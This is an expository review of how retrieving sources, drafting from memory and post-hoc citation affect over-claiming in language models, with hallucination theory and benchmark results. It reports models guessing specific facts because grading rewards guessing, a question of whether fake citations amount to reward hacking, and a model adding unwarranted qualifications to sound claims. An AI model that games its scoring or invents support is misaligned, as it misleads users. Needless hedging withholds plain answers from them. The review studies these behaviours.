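# Retrieving sources before writing versus writing from memory: effects on over-claiming in language models

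## The pipelines compared, and what counts as over-claiming

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model's predictions of the next token fit a very large body of text. The model can then write from what its weights retain of that text, or a search system can first find relevant documents and supply them to the model. Either way, the model can produce exact dates, names and figures that no evidence supports. Many studies have examined how often this happens under each arrangement, but they are hard to interpret, partly because researchers use the same words for different set-ups.

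### Memory in the weights, text in the context

Parametric memory is what a model can recall from its weights without reading a document. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) contrasted it with "non-parametric" memory, which in that paper was a Wikipedia index the model could search. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) named the task of answering from the weights alone "closed-book question answering".

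Language models can draw many facts from their weights. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes small models trained on anonymised text so that they would learn the language but few facts. On a closed-book version of SQuAD, a standard set of questions, an ordinary model with three billion parameters answered 39.7% correctly, while its counterpart trained on anonymised text answered 1.9% correctly.

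Retrieval changes a model's context but not its weights. The context is the text the model reads before it produces the next token: instructions, the user's question, any documents, and its own output so far. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, built a typical system for clinical questions. One model reads short summaries of the sections in four American heart and diabetes guidelines and picks up to six sections. The system then pastes the full text of those sections into the prompt, each under an identifier, with instructions to answer only from them and to say so when they contain nothing relevant. The model writing the answer still has all of its parametric memory available, and in a system like this, only the instruction to use the sections keeps it from mixing that memory with the retrieved text.

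### Four ways to produce a report

Suppose a user asks for a paragraph on a fisheries agreement between two countries, and the best page on the web is a short news notice. According to the notice, the two governments signed in Geneva after three rounds of talks, the agreement runs for ten years, and officials expect it to reduce cod catches. The notice gives no year, but the paragraph includes the sentence "The two governments signed the agreement in Geneva in 1987."

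In the simplest pipeline, draft-from-memory, the model answers the request without consulting any documents. Sentences about the signing of an agreement usually include a date, so the model supplies one, and it writes "1987" as fluently as "Geneva". The date may have appeared in the training text, or the model may have inferred it from many similar agreements from the late 1980s. A reader can't tell which from the sentence alone.

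In retrieve-then-draft, a system turns the request into a search query, ranks the passages it finds, and puts the best few into the context before the model writes. The usual form is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which typically searches once. With the notice in the context, the model can leave the year out or tell the reader that the notice doesn't include it. It can also add "in 1987" from memory and cite the notice at the end of the sentence. The sentence then looks better sourced than the closed-book version, but the year has no more support than before.

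Post-hoc citation adds sources to a finished draft. In the basic version, the model drafts from memory, then a second pass searches for evidence for each statement and attaches what it finds. Some versions also correct the draft. For the Geneva sentence, a search finds the notice, which matches the parties, the subject and the city but does not support the year. If the second pass looks only for a matching source, it attaches the notice and leaves the year in place, whereas comparing every detail would lead it to remove the year or search again.

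*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers on generating text with evidence, lists "preservation" among the measures for this pipeline. Preservation is how much of the draft survives the revision, and one version penalises every changed character. On that measure alone, a system scores best by leaving "1987" unchanged, though a companion score combines preservation with how well sources support the result.

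The last pipeline alternates. *SurveyWeave* (2026) describes deep research agents, such as the commercial ones from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, as systems that repeatedly plan searches, read sources and write a report grounded in what they find. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) spells out one such loop:

1. The agent runs a broad search and writes a deliberately sparse outline.
2. For each section it composes a query from the user's question, the outline and the draft so far, then retrieves documents and writes the section from them.
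3. It rereads the whole draft and either breaks a thin section into smaller ones, which sends it back to step 2, or stops.

An agent of this kind can notice that its paragraph on the agreement lacks a year and search for one, which a single search before writing does not allow. But its queries draw on the draft, which can introduce new errors. A remembered "1987" in an early version could become the search "Geneva fisheries agreement 1987", which will favour pages about other events of that year.

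### When sources arrive and when citations appear

"Retrieve-then-draft" describes when the model sees sources, while "post-hoc citation" describes when a person or program writes the citations, so the two aren't opposites. A RAG system need not cite anything, as Schreieder and colleagues point out; citation is an additional mechanism.

A system can retrieve sources before writing and add citations afterwards. The clearest example is a deployed product described in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead agent sends out subagents to search, collects their findings, and decides whether more research is needed. Once it has enough, a separate "CitationAgent" goes through the documents and the report to work out where the citations belong. This could fairly be called post-hoc citation, but evidence about models that draft from memory and then look for support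 does not apply to it, because the system gathers its sources before writing.

| | Citations during drafting | Citations after drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Sources in the context before drafting | The model writes from the notice and cites it as it goes. Example: the clinical system of Zhang and colleagues. | The model writes from the notice, and a separate pass places the citations. Example: the research system of Anthropic. |
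| No sources until after drafting | The model writes references from memory along with the text. A later search can only check them. | The model drafts from memory. A second pass searches and attaches what it finds. |

Anthropic also offers developers the top-left arrangement as a feature. Developers add documents to the context, and Claude cites the passages its claims are based on. A user gets the bottom-left arrangement by asking a chatbot without search for "a paragraph with references". For the Geneva sentence, the chatbot might cite a plausible but nonexistent treaty yearbook, including a volume and page number.

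Published labels often specify only when citations are added. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares citing while writing with citing afterwards, each with and without retrieval. Retrieval was the main driver of citation quality with either timing, so a comparison that changes both timing and retrieval can attribute a difference to the wrong one. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses "post-hoc" more narrowly, for methods that write an answer without citations and then trace its sources from the model's internal signals, such as its attention patterns, rather than searching the web for support.

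The survey gives a rough idea of how common each approach is in research. Schreieder and colleagues ran their search in February 2025 and kept 134 of 805 papers. They count 25 parametric approaches, where the model has to attribute its statements out of its own weights, and 126 non-parametric ones, which bring in outside sources (a paper can appear in both groups). The non-parametric ones divide as follows:

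| The survey's term | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Post-retrieval | Retrieve-then-draft; the name means that writing follows retrieval | 58% |
| In-context | The user supplies the documents, with no search | 20% |
| Post-generation | Draft first, then search for evidence | 18% |
| In-generation | The model decides while writing when to search | 4% |

These are shares of research papers, not of what people use. The 4% is probably the most out-of-date number in the table, since the research agents from OpenAI and Perplexity only appeared in 2025.

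### Three ways to over-claim

An over-claim is a claim that is more specific, broader or more confident than the available evidence supports. If the notice is the only evidence, "in 1987" is too specific. "The fishing nations of the region signed the agreement" is too broad, because the notice mentions only two governments. "The agreement reduced cod catches" is too confident, because the notice reports only an expectation.

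Zhang and colleagues sorted real cases in a similar way. They put 222 questions to fourteen models, asked for a verbatim quote behind every claim, and had another model judge whether the quote fully supported the claim. If it didn't, the judge chose among four faults. An unsupported addition is a point that isn't in the quote. Scope inflation widens the population, for instance from patients with diabetes to all patients. Strength inflation turns "may consider" into "should". A causal upgrade turns an association into a cause, which doesn't quite fit any of the three forms of over-claiming above but is closest to too much confidence.

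Across the fourteen models, 3,145 claims went beyond what their quotes supported. Additions account for 2,725 of them (87%), strength inflation for 293, scope inflation for 115 and causal upgrades for 12. If anything, this undercounts additions, because the judge had to classify a claim with both an addition and an overstatement as an overstatement. In one clinical example, similar to the Geneva year, the quote recommends counselling about low-dose aspirin to prevent preeclampsia, and the claim adds that treatment starts from 12 weeks' gestation.

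The judge saw only the short quote attached to each claim, so not all of those additions should be attributed to parametric memory. For Claude Opus 5, the attached quotes fully supported 37.1% of claims, but the figure rose to 85.1% when Zhang and colleagues searched the complete sections that the model had read. Most of the shortfall was due to poor quoting. Whether a claim counts as an over-claim therefore depends on the evidence it is checked against, and two studies that use different evidence can report very different rates for the same text.

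The terminology also varies between papers. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) uses "overclaim" only for overstated scope, exclusivity or certainty, and classifies a claim that no source confirms under "unverifiability". Under that scheme, "in 1987" is not an overclaim. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) uses "overcommitment" for a claim that is more specific than the evidence supports. Its remedy, backoff, is to replace the claim with a less specific one that the evidence does support, such as "in the 1980s", or to omit it if there is none.

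Confidence is the hardest of the three forms to measure. Abu Ahmad and colleagues scored how certain each sentence sounds, on a scale from 1 to 6, in paragraphs that models wrote on 2,500 scientific concepts. In the six models with complete results, the score did not correlate with how many claims were verified or how many references existed. The score is only a proxy for confidence, but the result suggests that readers can learn little about accuracy from a hesitant tone.

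### Unsupported, false, and badly cited

A claim is false when it conflicts with the facts, and unsupported when the evidence at hand does not establish it. A claim can be one without the other. If the governments did sign in 1987, the sentence is true but unsupported, so it is still an over-claim. If the notice has the city wrong, "in Geneva" is false even though the notice supports it. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where a claim can follow a guideline faithfully and still be inaccurate because the guideline is out of date.

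A correct date does no harm in a single sentence, wherever it came from. But a system that fills in every missing year will get some wrong, and the reader can't tell which.

Citations can fail in two ways. In a reference failure, the citation misdescribes its source or names one that does not exist, such as the treaty yearbook that no library holds. In a content failure, the source is real but does not support the claim, as when a writer cites the news notice for "1987". In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) test for both failures and count a claim as a hallucination if it fails either test. Many simpler checks catch only reference failures. Abu Ahmad and colleagues look up each reference in CrossRef, a registry of scholarly publications, and accept it if the title matches closely enough. This catches invented papers, but a real paper passes even if it does not support the claim.

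### Checking a text claim by claim

Most studies of over-claiming use a version of the same procedure. A program, usually another language model, splits the text into atomic claims, each a single factual statement that makes sense on its own. For example, the Geneva sentence splits into the claims that the two governments signed the agreement, that they signed it in Geneva, and that they signed it in 1987. The program then searches the web or a fixed collection for evidence on each claim. A judge, also usually a model, compares the claim with the evidence and labels it supported, refuted, or, if the evidence does not settle it, insufficient.

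Write $n_s$, $n_r$ and $n_u$ for the number of claims with each label, and $N = n_s + n_r + n_u$ for the total. Two summary figures are common, here as Saeed and Razniewski define them in *LLMpedia* (2026), a study of encyclopedia articles that models wrote from memory:

$$\text{supported share} = \frac{n_s}{N}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_r}$$

The only difference is that precision's denominator leaves out every claim the judge could not settle. Suppose a model writes ten claims about the fisheries agreement and the notice is the only evidence.

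| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Two governments signed the agreement. | Supported |
| The agreement concerns fisheries. | Supported |
| The governments signed in Geneva. | Supported |
| Three rounds of talks came first. | Supported |
| The agreement runs for five years. | Refuted |
| The governments signed in 1987. | Insufficient |
| The talks opened in Oslo. | Insufficient |
| The foreign ministers signed in person. | Insufficient |
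| Both parliaments ratified within a year. | Insufficient |
| Cod catches then fell by a third. | Insufficient |

The supported share is 4/10, or 40%, and precision is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. Deleting the last five claims, which are the confident specifics that nothing supports, doubles the supported share to 80% but leaves precision unchanged. Because a model can add any number of uncheckable details without lowering its precision, the supported share is the better measure of over-claiming, ideally reported with the insufficient share.

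Older work often cannot provide that breakdown. According to Saeed and Razniewski, FActScore established the procedure in 2023 with two labels, supported and not supported, and Wikipedia as the evidence. SAFE extended the search to Google in 2024, and VeriScore added the third label the same year. With two labels, the ten claims above would be scored as four supported and six not supported, without showing that the evidence contradicts one of the six and neither supports nor contradicts the other five.

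The size of the unit being judged matters as much as the labels. The Geneva sentence is two-thirds supported when split into atomic claims, but fails when judged whole. Zhang and colleagues judge whole sentences, and their results for Claude Opus 5 depend on how strict the standard is: 37.1% of claims have full support from their quotes, while 97.7% have at least partial support. The label "insufficient" also depends on how thoroughly the checker searched. Fan and colleagues observe that SAFE reads only search-engine snippets, and a program that does this can miss a supporting passage further down the page.

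A model can also easily get a high supported share by writing very little. VeriScore therefore combines the share with a measure of coverage, so that a text scores lower if it makes fewer supported claims than the median number of claims across the models under test.

A count of supported claims does not detect the opposite fault, adding doubts to sound claims when the evidence gives no reason for them. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. In paragraphs that analyse results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote 1.30 qualifications per 100 words with no basis in the material it had, compared with 0.04 in the originals. Two doctoral students then compared its rewrites with the full papers. They found that most of the claims it had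 retracted outright were overstatements, so some of its caution was justified, but they judged most of the added qualifications redundant. A study that rewards a model for claiming less therefore has to measure unnecessary qualifications separately.

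## Theory: why unsupported specifics arise and what sources can change

Language models almost never misspell a word, but they readily invent dates. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain that some facts follow no pattern a model could learn, and that most tests reward guessing such a fact more than answering "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, revised the argument for *Nature* and added experiments. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood, which excludes a guess that happens to be right, even though such a guess can still be an over-claim.

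### Facts that follow no pattern

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to give each piece of text roughly the probability with which it occurs in the training data. This data has no labels marking statements as true or false. Kalai and colleagues ask how often such a model would write errors even if all of its training text were true. To answer this, they compare writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid.

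Any language model can do the easier task. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. Give the model a mixture that is half real text and half random errors, and treat it as accepting a statement if it assigns the statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $\text{err}$ is the share of errors in what it writes, then

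$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The middle term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, is a weak measure of calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies. It compares the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold with the share of real text that does. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because otherwise the model could fit the data better just by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down.

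The proof has two cases. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a fairly high probability and so writes it fairly often. If it rejects valid statements, some real text lies below the threshold, and a calibrated model must put about as much of its own output there. Valid statements can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that output, so the rest is wrong.

Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell good spelling from bad. But if a person's birthday never appears in the training data, nothing about their name favours the right date over the 364 wrong ones. The signing year of a minor fisheries agreement is similarly hard to infer, although a model can narrow it down to a few decades.

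To estimate how common such facts are, Kalai and colleagues count singletons, meaning questions that the training data answer exactly once. The singleton rate $\text{sr}$ is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, $N$. By an old estimator of Alan Turing's, this rate approximates the chance that the next question will be one the data have never answered. A pretrained model still answers many of those questions with a specific date, because that is what the text does for similar people, and it is nearly always wrong. Putting honest "I don't know" replies in the training data doesn't remove the problem for the same reason. In a simplified setting where answers are random and each has only one possible wording, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

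$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - r_N - \delta, \qquad \text{where } r_N = \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and $r_N$ shrinks as the training data grow. Roughly, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. But the correction terms can lower this bound substantially. With perfect calibration, it is only 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.118 = 0.077 for a million training examples, and reaches 0.19 at about a billion. For country capitals, which the training data repeat many times and models rarely get wrong, the singleton rate is close to zero and the bound is uninformative.

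Kalai and colleagues report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the link between singletons and hallucination. Yet models are notorious for inventing academic references, even though these should have a low singleton rate because publications are listed on web pages, CVs and journal sites. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores a list of titles less reliably than a database does. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. Across 16 models, the quality of recalled references followed an S-shaped curve in model size and in how often the topic appears in training data. Together, these two factors explained about 60% of the variation. At the bottom of the curve, models filled in a standard template with invented details.

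The bound is about calibrated models, but Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration isn't enough to avoid errors. They use an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, which assumes that nothing distinguishes true statements from false ones outside the training data. Under that assumption, any model that gives some probability to unseen statements will very likely hallucinate, and more training data alone won't fix this. Hallucination is still avoidable, since a system that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Kalai and Vempala's framework has no prompts, so it doesn't cover a model that reads a document before it writes.

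### Why grading rewards a guess

Developers train a model further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements, and could in principle teach it to abstain when unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to evaluate models discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, which gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, answering scores $p$ points on average, so it is better than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. For example, if there is a 10% chance that the governments signed in 1987, giving that year scores 0.1 points on average.

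*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes multiple-choice questions, where even a blind guess has a positive expected score, from open questions, where guessing helps only if the model has some information about the answer. Training can create the same incentive to guess. When developers train a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and reward correct final answers, a response without the right number earns zero, so training never reinforces declining to answer.

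The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. The examiner picks a confidence threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score of answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p > t$, so a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. For a model that is 60% sure:

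| Threshold $t$ | Cost of an error | Expected score of answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 preprint gives the cost at $t = 0.75$ as 2, which looks like a slip. The formula gives 3, and the *Nature* version uses 3.)

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post published alongside the preprint, illustrates the problem using answers from two of the company's 2025 models to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

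| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though it is wrong almost three times as often. If each error loses one point, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −51. Both would have scored higher by declining every question. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious model, got more than half of its attempted answers wrong, so it was also too willing to answer.

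Kalai and colleagues later ran a similar comparison and told both GPT-5-mini and o4-mini to guess whenever they were unsure. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the ordinary test therefore came from abstaining rather than from knowing much less.

They also had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 generate two answers to each question and abstain if the two disagreed. For GPT-5, this safeguard cut accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each error carried a one-point penalty. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated how errors would be scored, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty. Without it, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 despite being told the scoring, so telling a model the penalty evidently doesn't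 make it good at judging when to answer.

### Objections to the incentive argument

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and bad incentives, without separating them empirically. It proposes to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to recall an answer in both cases, but the honest response differs. Although the study presents this as a complement to the theory, not a correction, the gap limits what one can conclude from OpenAI's table. The two models in the table differ in many ways besides how readily they guess, so it shows that accuracy can hide errors but not that accuracy-based grading caused them.

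Others doubt that better tests would change much. Xing, in *The Conversation*, argues that users want a confident answer to every question, and that checking whether a model is sure enough to answer takes more computation than guessing. On this view, the benchmarks reflect commercial pressure, which would remain if the scoring changed. The strong version of this argument seems wrong, since OpenAI released a model that declined to answer half the questions in SimpleQA. But Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely specify a confidence threshold, so a model that abstains well when given one may not do so in ordinary use.

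Using the scoring rule as a training reward is also difficult in practice. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error can make a model abstain so much early in training that it never recovers. Rewarding only correct answers improved accuracy but eliminated abstention. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports better results with moderate rewards for abstaining, which reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The incentive therefore influences behaviour in the direction the theory predicts, but developers need to choose the size of the reward carefully.

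None of this depends on where a model gets its information. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search doesn't find the answer. But retrieval can change how often the model has to guess.

### Storing facts versus looking them up

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, compare the two ways of answering a factual question. The first part of their argument is a counting exercise. A model with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each can be in at most $2^{bP}$ different states, and it needs a different state for every possible set of facts. If there are $|\mathcal{N}|$ people, and attribute $a$ (say, birthplace) has $|\mathcal{V}_a|$ possible values, then perfect recall requires

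$$P \ge \frac{|\mathcal{N}|}{b}\sum_{a}\log_2|\mathcal{V}_a|$$

In Houliston and colleagues' synthetic data, each person has a birthplace, birth date, address and occupation, with 7, 16,800, 213 and 100 possible values respectively, or about 31 bits per person. Real models seem to store around 2 bits per parameter, so the minimum is about four parameters per fact. In experiments with tiny models, Houliston and colleagues needed roughly eight per fact for 95% recall. The models needed fewer parameters when the facts followed a pattern, with members of a family sharing most of their attributes.

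Looking facts up has no such limit. Houliston and colleagues construct a small transformer (the standard architecture of language models) that recognises which attribute the question is about, copies the person's name into a database query, and copies the returned value into its answer. The transformer's size depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of people. In their experiments, models with database access memorised the answers when there were few. Above about 1,000 facts, they learned to query the database instead, and the number of parameters they needed levelled off.

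Memorising facts can also weaken a model's other abilities. When Houliston and colleagues trained existing models of up to eight billion parameters to memorise as many as 50,000 facts, the models got worse at a general language test, and the smaller ones declined most. Training them to use a database instead had almost no such effect. *T1* (2025) proves a similar result for arithmetic, where a calculator removes the need to memorise a table of sums. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) concluded from experiments that retrieval can be a more efficient way to store facts than parameters.

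These theorems assume that the database returns the correct value whenever the query is well formed. A web search doesn't guarantee this. For example, it might return the news notice about the fisheries agreement, which includes the right city but not the year.

### Copying, recall and mixtures of the two

A model with a source in its context can copy the answer instead of recalling it. Copying relies on attention heads, components that carry information from earlier parts of the text to the place where the model is writing. Recall depends heavily on other components called feed-forward layers, along with some different attention heads.

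Researchers can shift the balance by intervening on these parts. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) studied cases where a model answered from memory despite having a passage to read. Multiplying the strongest attention to the passage by ten, in three layers, shifted the model towards answering from it. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reproduced an earlier finding that strengthening or weakening particular attention heads changes how often a model repeats a false statement from its context instead of the fact it learned in training. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) finds copying easier to induce than recall. It also describes work by Minder and colleagues, who found a single direction in one layer of fine-tuned models that controls their sensitivity to context.

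Developers can't reliably keep memory out of sourced text by adjusting one head. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that "context heads" and "memory heads" can swap roles when the degree of conflict between memory and context changes slightly.

How often models follow the source depends on the set-up. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models a false but confidently worded sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, and then asked the question it answered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time. When each model gave its own answer before seeing the sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Models followed the false sentence less often when the subject was well known. In this second version, Llama 4 Maverick followed it for 84.6% of obscure subjects but only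 53.8% of popular ones. Instructing the models to use their own knowledge reduced copying further, to between 6% and 71% depending on the model.

In the second version, the model was also told that a new source disagreed, so the drop may not be entirely due to the model having committed to an answer. The more striking result is that the model almost always copied the source in the first version. This means that a model will usually repeat what its source states, even when the source is wrong, so putting a source in the context improves grounding more reliably than it improves truth.

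The missing year involves no such conflict because the notice has no year to copy, so the model can supply one from memory. Jeripity Venkata summarises work by Sun and colleagues that identified two internal faults that could mix memory into the text even when the source has the answer. Attention heads lose information from the source, and feed-forward layers overwrite it with facts from the model's memory.

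Besides failing to supply a correct answer, an irrelevant search result can make a model abandon one it learned in training. Jeripity Venkata cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues that found models abandoned a learned answer more than 60% of the time when the context contained other text, whether or not that text was relevant.

### When retrieval reduces wrong answers

Whether retrieval helps overall depends on how often it finds what the question needs. Suppose that for a share $s$ of questions the retrieved text contains enough information to answer, which researchers call sufficient context. The model answers a share $e_1$ of those questions wrongly, and a share $e_2$ of the rest. Abstentions don't count as wrong. If $e_0$ is the share it gets wrong with no sources at all, retrieval reduces wrong answers when

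$$s\,e_1 + (1-s)\,e_2 < e_0$$

As long as $e_2$ is larger than $e_1$, this rearranges to

$$s > \frac{e_2 - e_0}{e_2 - e_1}$$

Take some invented values, with $e_1 = 0.05$ throughout:

| Wrong without sources, $e_0$ | Wrong with insufficient context, $e_2$ | Retrieval helps once $s$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The model in the first row guesses often, and search helps it even if more than half of the searches fail. The second model often abstains when it has no sources, so it makes few errors to begin with, and search adds more unless the search system is excellent. In the third row, the same model abstains nearly as well with inadequate sources as with none, and only half of the searches need to succeed to avoid adding errors. Teaching a cautious model to recognise an inadequate source may help more than improving its search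 engine.

$e_2$ could be higher than $e_0$ even though the model could ignore an unhelpful page. One possible reason is that a page on the right subject leads the model to answer questions it would otherwise have declined. But part of the difference can come from the questions. Search tends to fail on obscure subjects, where memory is weak too, so a model would get more of those questions wrong with or without sources. To test whether retrieval itself makes a model guess more, an experiment has to compare $e_2$ with the closed-book error rate on the same questions, not with the overall $e_0$.

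The condition also ignores correct answers. Suppose the cautious model gets 20% of questions right and 10% wrong from memory. With retrieval at $s = 0.7$ and $e_2 = 0.50$, it gets 18.5% wrong, and we can assume it gets 66% right. Under the scoring rule above, retrieval is better if the penalty for an error is less than about 5.4 points, a threshold of about 0.84. Choosing retrieval would therefore be easy for trivia but harder for drug doses.

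### Long texts and partly supported claims

The analysis so far treats an answer as right, wrong or absent, which suits test questions better than reports. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a long response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, though they note that degrees of error would be more natural. The simple version soon stops being useful as texts get longer. If each of a report's 100 claims independently has a 2% chance of being false, 87% of such reports count as errors. Halving the rate to 1% lowers that only to 63%, even though the reports contain half as many false claims on average.

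Three-way scoring also has no category for a vaguer answer. Suppose a model is 30% confident in "1987" and 90% confident in "the 1980s". At a threshold of 0.75 it should give the decade, but a grader that accepts only the exact year will give it no credit. Kalai and colleagues recognise that a model can express uncertainty by omitting details or hedging, but their analysis covers only the decision whether to answer.

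Sufficient context has a similar limitation, because it depends on the question. The news notice is sufficient for answering where the governments signed, but not when. A paragraph about the agreement might answer both questions, so the paragraph has no single value of $s$. A model writing freely also doesn't have to answer every question, so it can leave out the year, but a test that asks for the year counts that omission as a failure.

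The theory explains least about claims that go beyond their source. In the lookup theorems, the database returns one value and the model copies it whole. But a model can copy nearly every word of the notice's sentence about cod catches and still drop "expect". Neither the capacity bound nor the work on copying and recall predicts how often this happens. If catches did later fall, a theory that counts only false statements as errors would not count this omission.

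## The same model with and without search

To test whether sources reduce over-claiming, a researcher can give a model the same questions with and without a search tool. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly without web access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). With web search it answers 95.1% correctly, as Fan and colleagues note, so it is wrong on at most 4.9%. Scores can't go much higher, because SimpleQA has an estimated error rate of about 3%.

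Each SimpleQA question has a single undisputed answer, which makes the set easy for any model that can look things up. A report is harder because it contains many claims, some of which depend on a detail deep inside a long document. Fan and colleagues built the HalluHard benchmark to test models on this kind of writing.

### How HalluHard works

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of those papers have between 5 and 30 citations, and the other half more than 1,000. After each of the first two answers, a second language model writes a natural follow-up question in the role of the user, so the model under test writes three answers per conversation. Every question ends with an instruction to support factual claims with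 inline citations.

HalluHard compares a chatbot's responses to requests for "a paragraph with references" with search off and with search on. Without search, the model has to write its references from memory. The judge checks only claims that have a citation, so the comparison provides little evidence about how often a model errs when nobody asks for citations.

To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues ran 100 of the opening questions in each of the first three fields and sampled up to five claims from each answer. This gives at most 1,500 claims per model and field. For each claim, the judge (a pipeline built on GPT-5-mini) works as follows:

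1. It searches the web, up to five times, until it has enough evidence to decide.
2. It opens the most promising pages and PDFs and keeps about 1,500 words of the most relevant text.
3. It decides whether the reference exists exactly as the model described it.
4. It decides whether the source fully supports the claim. Partial support counts as a failure.

Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks the whole answer for packages, functions or installation commands that do not exist. An answer fails if it contains even one. The coding figures are therefore percentages of answers, while the others are percentages of claims.

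Two postgraduate students checked by hand about 120 claims that the judge had assessed, taken from ten answers to research questions. The students agreed on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content. The judge's verdicts matched their consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content. SAFE, the older method that reads only search snippets, matched it on 81.8% of content. In a separate check of 100 legal claims, a human reviewer accepted 94% of the judge's verdicts on references and 86% on content.

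Most of the disagreements were about strictness. For example, the judge rejected a reference to a 1992 physics article because its last page was 645 and the model had written 644. Some of the failures HalluHard counts would therefore not bother most readers. The judge also sometimes accepts a claim that goes beyond its source. About one content verdict in eight is open to dispute, so differences of two or three percentage points mean little, but differences of twenty or more are hard to attribute to the judge's errors.

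### Results with search on and off

Fan and colleagues could compare only two models with and without search, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and GPT-5.2 Thinking (December 2025), because the judge could not open the links that Gemini's search returned and the open-weight models had no built-in search. The figures below are the percentages of claims that failed, or of answers that failed for coding.

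| | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

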